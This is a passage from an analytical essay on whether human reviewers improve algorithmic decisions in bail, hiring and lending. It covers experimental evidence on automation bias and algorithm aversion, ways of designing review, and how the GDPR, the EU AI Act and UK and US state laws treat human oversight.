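The 10% of judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. They also had similar experience and politics, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To find out what set them apart, the researchers built a second algorithm that imitated judges' decisions using the facts already in the risk score. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests they made good use of other facts. The remaining judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever else they considered seems to have made their decisions less accurate.

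Some evidence suggests what the other judges got wrong. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from pretrial staff, such as signs that a defendant might threaten a witness. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey about when to demand money for bail, they gave more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

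A court would like to let the better judges override the algorithm and discourage the rest from doing so, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably. The researchers could estimate how many good judges there were more confidently than they could name them. The judges averaged about 610 cases and 110 overrides each, and no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

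The result may also not apply to judges who listen to defendants. In this court, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who questioned a defendant and his employer for half an hour would be more likely to learn something that wasn't in the algorithm's data.

### Reviewers and discriminatory recommendations

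Organisations also rely on human reviewers to stop algorithms from treating women or minorities unfairly. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this safeguard for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

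Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. They could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

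About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic one about equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. But the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

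Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Those without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The low rate of agreement with the AI supports this, but a reviewer can disagree with an AI most of the time and still be influenced by its bias.

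People closely followed biased advice in an experiment on résumé screening. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people assess candidates for 16 occupations alongside a simulated AI that recommended candidates of some races over others. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people who worked without AI chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, people picked the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time.

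The candidates in that experiment were equally qualified, which may explain why people followed the AI so readily. When either choice is reasonable, a reviewer has no reason to reject the AI's. As with judges' sentences, the bias is visible only when someone compares many choices, so even careful reviewers who check one case at a time will tend to miss it.

### Accepting the advice that fits one's own views

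Reviewers may follow an algorithm when its advice matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes and reject it otherwise, a tendency called selective adherence. If they do, there is little reason to expect more than half of the advice they override to be wrong. A reviewer who shares an algorithm's bias would also leave its mistakes in place, and would overrule a fair algorithm.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed that people are more likely to follow an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype (cited in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). Participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's research did not follow an algorithm's advice in general, but they were significantly more likely to follow a negative assessment when it concerned someone from an ethnic minority that people often stereotype.

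Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach looked for the same tendency in hiring. They asked 260 German speakers, most of whom had no experience in human resources, to review an algorithm's scores for applicants to two jobs. The researchers matched the applicants in pairs with equal qualifications. For half the participants, the algorithm gave the applicants in each pair nearly equal scores. For the others, it scored Turkish applicants 10 points below equally qualified Germans. Participants could change any score.

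Of the 130 people who saw the biased scores, 54 (41%) later said the algorithm had favoured Germans. So did 15 of the 130 who saw fair scores, which suggests that some of the 54 were guessing. On average, people who saw the biased scores partly corrected them, whether or not they reported noticing the bias. Compared with edits to the fair scores, their edits closed about 4 points of the 10-point gap between Turkish and German applicants.

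The evidence that prejudice determined who made corrections is weak. The researchers tested whether three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people predicted how much participants changed the scores for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation. Six independent tests have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The measure of changes was also poor, because it added up all the changes, including any that made the bias worse. In a separate test, people who reported more negative feelings towards Turkish people were slightly less likely to notice the bias.

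The experiment on Italian and German professionals offers little further support. Gaudeul and colleagues say that the professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But someone who prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men even if she ignores it. A better test is to compare how strongly people's preferences affected their choices with and without an AI. Those preferences had as much influence with the fair AI, and with the generic one, as with no AI.

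So selective adherence may be common in some settings, but these experiments do not show that it is common in general. They do show that a fair algorithm won't remove a reviewer's own bias. She may also not realise she is reintroducing it, since Celiktutan and colleagues found that people see bias more readily in an algorithm's ratings than in their own.

### Designs that make people follow an algorithm more

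A design can improve decisions by making people follow a good algorithm more often, or by helping them tell when it is right and when it is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested the first approach, which is easier to achieve but makes decisions worse when the algorithm performs worse than the people using it.

One design lets people adjust the algorithm's output slightly. Dietvorst and colleagues found that this makes people willing to use an imperfect algorithm, apparently because they want some control over the result. A tight limit on adjustments also limits the damage people can do. If a loan officer can move a credit score by at most 5 points, she can't make it more than 5 points less accurate, but she also can't correct most of a 50-point error.

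A yes-or-no decision can't be adjusted slightly, but a bank could limit the number of overrides. Suppose the officer who overrode 20 decisions could override only 6. If she kept the 6 she was surest about, and 4 of them corrected errors, accuracy would rise from 90 to 92 instead of falling to 80. This works only if she is more confident when she is right, which is often not true of overconfident people.

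Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a small average effect (0.23). Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best (0.55). One of the most promising approaches, according to the paper, is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. These results concern whether people accept algorithms. A popular algorithm can still be wrong, and a message about its popularity would make people follow its bad advice as well as its good advice.

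Telling people about an algorithm's record is better, because what they are told depends on how well the algorithm performs. Bigman and Gray found that a better record can persuade most people to choose a computer over a doctor. An accurate record should also make people use a bad algorithm less. Knowing the record helps a reviewer decide how often to override the algorithm, but it does not help her find the errors.

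Public pressure also makes people follow algorithms more without using them better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. A judge who follows a recommendation to jail a defendant avoids the risk of blame for a later crime, even if the defendant would not have committed one.

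Recommendations can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, she has a recommendation to cite in her defense if the decision turns out badly. If so, designers influence decisions by choosing where to set the line between "release" and "detain", even if they give judges no new information about a defendant.

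Criticising human decision-makers can also make people more favourable to AI. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents said how likely they thought an AI and human recruiters would be to discriminate against them in public-sector hiring. A randomly chosen half answered about humans first, and they then saw AI as less problematic. Those who considered AI first became more critical of human recruiters.

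The university's account does not include the size of these effects. But any change in opinion came from the order of two questions, which is not evidence about whether an AI is fair. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that people who want the public to accept AI may therefore stress human failings instead of showing that a particular system works fairly. Human bias is a good reason to consider an algorithm, but a hiring department still has to test the one it plans to use.

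### Showing confidence and dividing the work

A reviewer needs a way to tell the algorithm's good decisions from its bad ones if she is to correct more errors than she adds. One candidate is the algorithm's confidence in each decision. Steyvers and colleagues found that a language model's internal probabilities can separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than people do when they read its explanations. A reviewer could look more closely at decisions with a low probability.

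Showing people the AI's confidence has not clearly helped. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. People may give the confidence figure too little weight, or stop checking when it is high, as they did in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky.

The 2026 update found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers, but it reports this only for the comparison with people working alone. We would expect the same result if explanations simply made people follow a stronger AI more often, whether its advice was good or bad.

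A bank could also use the program's confidence to decide which cases the officer reviews. Suppose the 18 applications it is least sure about contain 6 of its 10 errors, and the officer reviews only those. As before, she overrides half of the errors and one in six of the correct decisions, so she corrects 3 errors and spoils 2 correct decisions. Accuracy is 91%, up from 80% when she reviewed everything. Most of the improvement comes from not having her review the other 82 decisions, where the program was rarely wrong.

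The calculation assumes she is as good at the uncertain cases as at the others. If the program's confidence is low because the file is confusing, she may find it confusing too. She would also never see the 4 errors the program made with high confidence, so those applicants would need another way to get a hearing.

Limited evidence supports dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2024 review, only 3 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The combined result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but chance could explain it. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone and whichever of the two performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

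### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

A reviewer who sees a recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it. If the bank makes her record her own decision before it shows her the program's, she has to read the file and form an opinion. The bank can then compare two independent decisions and send the cases where they differ to a second officer.

The design could also make decisions worse. People tend to give their first estimate too much weight, and a loan officer who has just decided to refuse a loan may defend her decision against good advice. If the program is much more accurate than the officer, a design that strengthens her attachment to her own view will increase errors.

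Researchers often ask people to decide before seeing a program's advice so that they can measure how much people rely on it. To learn whether deciding first helps, they have to compare these people with others who see the advice immediately, and measure how much good and bad advice each group accepts. Even if deciding first does help, it may not stop reviewers from gradually adopting the program's bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants did so even though they always gave their own estimate first.

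### Hiding irrelevant traits

An organisation can prevent some biased overrides by hiding the information that causes them. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) credit auditions behind a screen with increasing the share of women that orchestras hire. US courts similarly keep a defendant's criminal record from influencing the verdict, with some exceptions, but consider it in sentencing.

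Hiding a trait from reviewers can reduce their bias even if they are unaware of that bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, only the fair AI was blind to gender and nationality. The professionals saw both and continued to favour Germans. If the interface had hidden both traits from them too, they could not have overruled the AI because of an applicant's nationality, unless they inferred it from other details.

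People and algorithms can often infer personal characteristics from other information. A name or a school may reveal someone's background, and a postcode may reveal race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Hertwig and colleagues describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that did not use race but still gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of illness, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients because these patients had less access to care.

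Hiding a relevant trait can harm the group it is meant to protect. Women released before trial reoffend less than men with similar records, so an algorithm that ignores gender overestimates women's risk. Including gender would let a court jail fewer people, especially women, without endangering the public, though whether the law should allow this is a separate question.

Hiding traits also makes discrimination harder to catch. A recruiter who can't see applicants' nationality can't notice that the algorithm rejects Italians. An employer could solve this by hiding nationality from the people who review applications and having someone else compare the results by nationality.

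### Showing reviewers their own decisions

A reviewer may not know that her overrides make decisions worse. A bank could send a loan officer a monthly report showing how many of the loans she granted against the program's advice were later repaid, and whether she overruled it more often for men than for women. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Professionals interviewed for that study complained that they got no feedback, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

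The study did not test this recommendation. The nearest support comes from Celiktutan and colleagues, whose participants corrected more of their own bias when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm. That suggests a report should present a reviewer's decisions without making her defend them, perhaps by mixing them with other people's. In the résumé experiment, taking an implicit association test before screening reduced bias by 13%, according to HCAMag. The test, which measures how quickly people connect social groups with particular qualities, may remind people that they could be biased, but it does not show them how they have decided real cases.

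A report on a reviewer's accuracy would need a lot of data. If 60 of her 100 overrides corrected errors, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so her true rate might be barely above the required half. The officer who overrides 20 decisions in 100 would have to review 500 applications to reach 100 overrides. For many of those applications, the bank would never learn which decision was right, because it can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

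Patterns across groups are easier to find than errors, because the bank doesn't have to know the correct answer in each case. It can compare how often an officer overrules the program for men and for women with similar files. A difference would not prove bias, but the officer could then be asked to explain it.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can avoid waiting for outcomes by adding test cases whose right answers it already knows. Goulas and colleagues did something similar when they gave teachers exercises with wrong marks. A bank could insert a fictitious application for which the program recommends a loan even though the file shows that the applicant's employer is closing. If the officer approves it, the bank knows that she missed the evidence.

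The bank also has to plant applications that the program decided correctly. Otherwise, an officer who overrides everything will get a perfect score for catching every planted error, even though she also reverses every correct decision. With both kinds of case, the bank can measure how many errors she corrects and how many good decisions she spoils, then calculate her effect at the program's usual error rate. The officer in the original example would correct half of the errors and spoil a sixth of the correct decisions, so she should not review a program that is right 90% of the time, because she would spoil more decisions than she corrected.

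A few test cases won't measure an individual reviewer well. A reviewer who catches 5 of 10 planted errors could have a true detection rate of about 20% to 80%. Catching 50 of 100 would narrow that range to about 40% to 60%. An organisation could reach 100 cases sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, which would show whether the arrangement works but not which reviewers are good at catching errors.

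Testing can also change the behaviour it measures. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may read more carefully, or they may become suspicious and reject more good decisions. If the bank plants many more errors than the program normally makes, its officers may learn to override too often. Keeping planted errors nearly as rare as real ones avoids this, but the test then takes longer.

The method works best when everyone agrees on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about what a fair outcome is in hiring, which makes it hard to show that an AI misled a reviewer. Matched applicants partly solve this problem. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, two equally qualified people should have received about the same score, so nobody had to decide whether an applicant deserved 70 points or 80. An employer could plant such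 pairs among real applications and see how much of the score gap its recruiters remove.

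## What the law requires and what it assumes about human reviewers

The law rarely obliges banks or employers to test their reviewers in this way. Legislators usually require a person to take part in a decision, or to be available to reconsider it, without asking how well that person decides. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that people must be free to depart from an algorithm's output, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. These policies protect against error only if people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong.

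### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". This right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

An organisation may still let a program decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

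Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer takes a real part in the decision. If the program decides alone, the applicant can usually ask for an officer to intervene afterwards. In both cases, the drafters assumed that the officer's involvement protects the applicant, but set no standard for how accurate or impartial the officer has to be.

European data protection authorities, in guidance that Green quotes, require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant information. Under this guidance, a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer glance at each refusal, though a literal reading of the article would allow it.

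Courts can also look at what reviewers actually do. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts were automated, because the company had not shown that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using the GDPR's right of access to their data. Without that right, a driver might never learn whether anyone had looked at their case.

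### When a score counts as a decision

Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details, which it called a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

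In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

The Court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank would have to give the applicant an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had produced the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty under Article 22. A score can therefore fall under the article even if a bank officer is the last person to handle the application.

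This makes people's legal rights depend on how far a lender relies on an algorithm, and the Court did not say how much reliance is enough. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that rate alone does not show whether its officers deferred to the score or read each file and found good reasons to refuse. A court could learn more from applications in which the file contradicts the low score, since an officer who still refuses them is probably relying on the score.

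### Pending changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were also reluctant to change its structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop that part of the proposal. According to the Council's *Explanatory Note* (2026), the April 2026 text kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions.

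The governments did want to clarify the exception for contracts. A bank could always have a loan officer decide, so on a strict reading an automated decision is never "necessary" for a loan. The Council of the EU (2026) rejected that reading in the preamble to a draft from May, explaining that a bank may use a program even if a human could have made the decision. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention, but more of them would probably have to ask for it.

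Article 22 remains in force unchanged while these negotiations continue. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

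### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to many systems that only advise people. Its rules for high-risk AI cover uses such as hiring, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and helping judges, although a system may be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions. A loan officer's involvement might take a credit-scoring system outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not by itself take the system outside the AI Act.

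Article 14 of the act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
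- stop it safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So a bank that uses such a system to assess loan applications would have to give its loan officers time to read the files as well as a way to override the program.

The drafters recognised that people can trust AI too much, and they seem to have assumed that knowing about this tendency helps people resist it. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check a system's output, and in Peters and Scharlau's experiments, warnings tended to worsen people's performance. Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, which was more common among the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

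The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently misses half of the false matches, only a quarter will get past both. But if both checkers mistake the same lookalikes for matches, nearly half may still get through, so the value of the second checker depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

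None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Part of the Omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage*, an interview with an EDRi adviser, notes that the postponement is already in force, unlike the changes to the GDPR. Regulators could use the delay to decide what "effectively" means in Article 14, and whether a developer has to show that real reviewers catch the system's errors.

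### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 and reversed the default. Organisations may now generally let a program make significant decisions alone if they tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

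Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. When organisations judge whether human involvement is meaningful, they must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's reliability or behaviour. The government can also make regulations specifying what does and does not count as meaningful.

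The British approach relies heavily on people noticing that something is wrong and complaining. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that they may be harmed while they wait for one. A rejected applicant who does not know that the program misread her income has no obvious reason to complain. A regulator could find such errors by checking a sample of the cases where nobody asked for a review.

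### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations, approved in 2025, define human involvement in more detail than the GDPR does. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A decision falls outside the rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

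A business covered by the rules must tell people about the technology and its use and, in many cases, let them opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For hiring and some other uses, it also need not offer one if the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules contain no similar test for the human who would decide instead.

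People tend to keep whichever decision-maker they start with, so letting them opt out of an algorithm probably leads to far fewer human decisions than requiring them to opt in. Bambauer and Risch conclude from this tendency that lawmakers should choose the default with care. It also makes the number of people who opt out a poor measure of how many would want a human if they had to choose.

In September 2026, California also adopted a law against dismissals decided by AI alone. Such a ban raises the same difficulty as Article 22, because a manager who signs every dismissal the system recommends has, in a sense, taken part. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have gone further, requiring a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations or samples of the worker's output, when an employer relied mainly on the system.

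Colorado's AI law of 2024 covers systems that are a substantial factor in important decisions about people, so a business does not automatically avoid the law by adding a human reviewer. Businesses would have to assess the risk of discrimination and offer an appeal against unfavourable decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, and work on a replacement continued during the year. The 2024 text is an example of a different legal design, but it may not describe businesses' current duties.

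### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that oversight policies rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments show they do badly. People often follow incorrect recommendations and override correct ones. Police in London thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often rejected recommendations to release defendants and jailed them instead.

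He finds little support for the usual remedies. Most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already override an algorithm, and explanations can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. An algorithm can also change how reviewers weigh the factors in a case. In simulated cases, judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without realising it. A judge who is supposed to balance the score against a defendant's family circumstances may therefore give those circumstances less weight than if she had not seen the score.

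Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. This could lead to worse decisions if the algorithm is good. If an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 90 times. A regulator who expected the reviewer to disagree 20 times would force her to overturn at least 10 correct decisions.

Green's evidence justifies expecting oversight to fail unless someone has shown that it works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. He mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors. He also cites experiments in which people and an algorithm did better together when the people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges do better than the algorithm they override.

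His second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision on Eric Loomis's appeal. The court allowed judges to consider the risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

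Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court doubted the tool's accuracy or fairness, he argues, it should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

Oversight can also shift blame to people with little power. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief himself had said that the technology misidentified people 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to introduce the system.

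These examples show how officials can use human oversight as an excuse, but not how often an agency would have abandoned a bad system if it could not have promised that a human would check it. The experiment in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions, but made those decisions less accurate, suggests that the danger is real. Its size is harder to judge, because an agency might have bought the same system anyway for its low cost.

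### Making agencies show that oversight works

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would first publish a written justification, which the public or an elected body would then have to approve.

Green would forbid some uses however accurate the algorithm was. He includes police facial recognition because better oversight would not remove its threat to civil liberties. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, is open to inspection, and meets a higher standard when mistakes would do more harm.

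| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Humans alone |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test them together. Developers could begin with lay people in a laboratory, where experiments are quick and mistakes harm nobody, and then test the officials who would use the system. The agency could introduce the system only if these tests suggested that it improved human decisions and that people could oversee it as intended. The agency would then monitor how officials used the system, for instance by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group.

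Green bases his model for public approval on existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as they do when they make regulations.

This would prevent an agency from treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. But laboratory tests may overstate how well reviewers perform, since officials may read more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Public approval doesn't ensure accuracy either, because voters may reject a good algorithm after one well-publicised mistake.

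The proposal also treats algorithms and people unequally. When an agency cannot show that an algorithm helps, Green would by default leave most decisions to humans. His experiments would show how well officials decide without the algorithm, but an agency that never proposes an algorithm would not have to run them, so a benefits office whose staff make many mistakes could carry on as before. Green notes that other rules already constrain officials' discretion, and people can challenge many decisions in court, but these checks do not usually measure how accurate officials are.

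### Dignity, appeal and responsibility

Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who faces prison or loses a benefit may be entitled to have a person consider her case, listen to her and answer for the result. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whose work Bambauer and Risch cite, argue that democratic equality sometimes requires human judgement. In their view, those who judge others should be open to judgement in the same way, and a program, unlike a judge, could never be a defendant.

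On this view, a human judge might be worth having even if she were somewhat less accurate than an AI system. But the view does not justify most of the arrangements Green criticises, because a claimant gains little dignity from an official who approves a refusal in ten seconds. Respect requires an official with time to understand the case and the power to change the outcome, so defenders of human review have their own reasons to reject a token check.

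The case for human review is stronger for appeals. Green expects reviewers who intervene after a decision to override algorithms badly, but most of his evidence comes from people who saw a prediction and a file. A claimant who appeals can bring new information, such as a hospital letter explaining why she missed a deadline. An official who is poor at spotting errors in a file may still understand the letter. Researchers would have to study real appeals to find out whether this advantage outweighs the harm done when officials reverse correct decisions because an appellant was persuasive. Appeals also don't require a human decision in every case, so this defence of review is compatible with Huq's rejection of a general right to a human decision.

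Responsibility is a weaker reason for putting a reviewer at the end of the process. The loan officer can answer for ignoring a closure notice in a file, but not reasonably for a flawed program that her bank bought or a target that leaves her two minutes per application. If only her name appears on the decision, the bank's managers may escape questions that only they could answer. A law could make the officer responsible for her own review and a named executive responsible for the system and her working conditions.

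Bambauer and Risch add the democratic argument that lawmakers should consider what people want from a decision-maker, even if they eventually overrule those preferences, because reforms that ignore public opinion lose legitimacy and are harder to carry out. They would also treat high-stakes decisions differently from minor ones. Most people in their survey readily gave up a human decision-maker for a practical advantage, so their argument supports a right to human review in serious cases better than it supports requiring review of every automated decision.

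### How the rules deal with the two kinds of error

People can trust AI too much, and can also overestimate the humans who might decide instead. The rules deal mainly with the first problem. The table leaves out California's law on dismissals and describes Colorado's law as it was passed in 2024.

| Rule | Protection against too much trust in AI | Evidence required about the algorithm | Evidence required about the human reviewer |
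|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A token review does not count | None in the article | None |
| EU AI Act | Reviewers must be aware of automation bias and able to override | Accuracy tests and checks for bias in the data | Competence and training, but no test of their decisions |
| UK act of 2025 | Human involvement must be meaningful | None in the new provisions | None |
| California privacy regulations | Reviewers must analyse the output and other information | Some exemptions depend on the system working without unlawful discrimination | Must know how to interpret the output, but no test of their decisions |
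| Colorado law of 2024 | Appeal, with human review where feasible | Assessment of discrimination risks | None |

None of these rules explicitly requires an organisation to measure whether its reviewers are accurate or unbiased. A recruiter can have the right training, consult all the relevant information and still prefer German applicants to equally qualified Turkish ones. Because of the bias blind spot, an inspector would learn little from a signed statement that she considered each case fairly.

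Discrimination law applies whether a recruiter or a program rejects an applicant, and statistics about past decisions can sometimes help prove a claim. But an applicant usually has to bring the claim after the harm, often without knowing how the employer treated other applicants. The AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to look for bias before they sell a high-risk system.

Legislators may have thought this difference reasonable. A single program can repeat the same error across a country, while a prejudiced official affects only the people she deals with. Developers can also run a program on thousands of test cases overnight, which nobody can do with a judge. These are good reasons to examine algorithms more strictly, but they do not justify assuming that a reviewer improves an algorithm's decisions. The organisation could test that assumption by measuring how well the reviewer and the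 algorithm decide together.

The rules also do little about reviewers who reject good advice. Green mentions that Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. A law requiring this everywhere would discourage careless overrides, but it would also discourage an officer from correcting a real error late in the day. To avoid favouring either mistake, the organisation could ask reviewers for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, including those where they agreed with the algorithm.

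### A rule that demands evidence about both

A law could require an organisation to compare the realistic alternatives before it chose one. Suppose a benefits office wants to use a program. It takes past claims that a panel has examined thoroughly, removes the original decisions, and measures how its officials do alone, how the program does alone, and how officials do when they review the program's output. The results might look like this:

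| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | Eligible people refused, group A | Eligible people refused, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 150 | 8% | 14% |
| Program alone | 100 | 9% | 9% |
| Officials reviewing the program | 120 | 8% | 12% |

In this invented example, officials who review every claim add 20 errors per 1,000 to the program's own and bring back part of the gap between the groups. The law could require the office to publish these figures and explain why it wants officials to review every claim despite the extra errors, without forcing it to let the program decide alone. The office might then have officials hear appeals instead. If the officials had corrected more errors than they added, the office would have had good evidence for having them review every claim.

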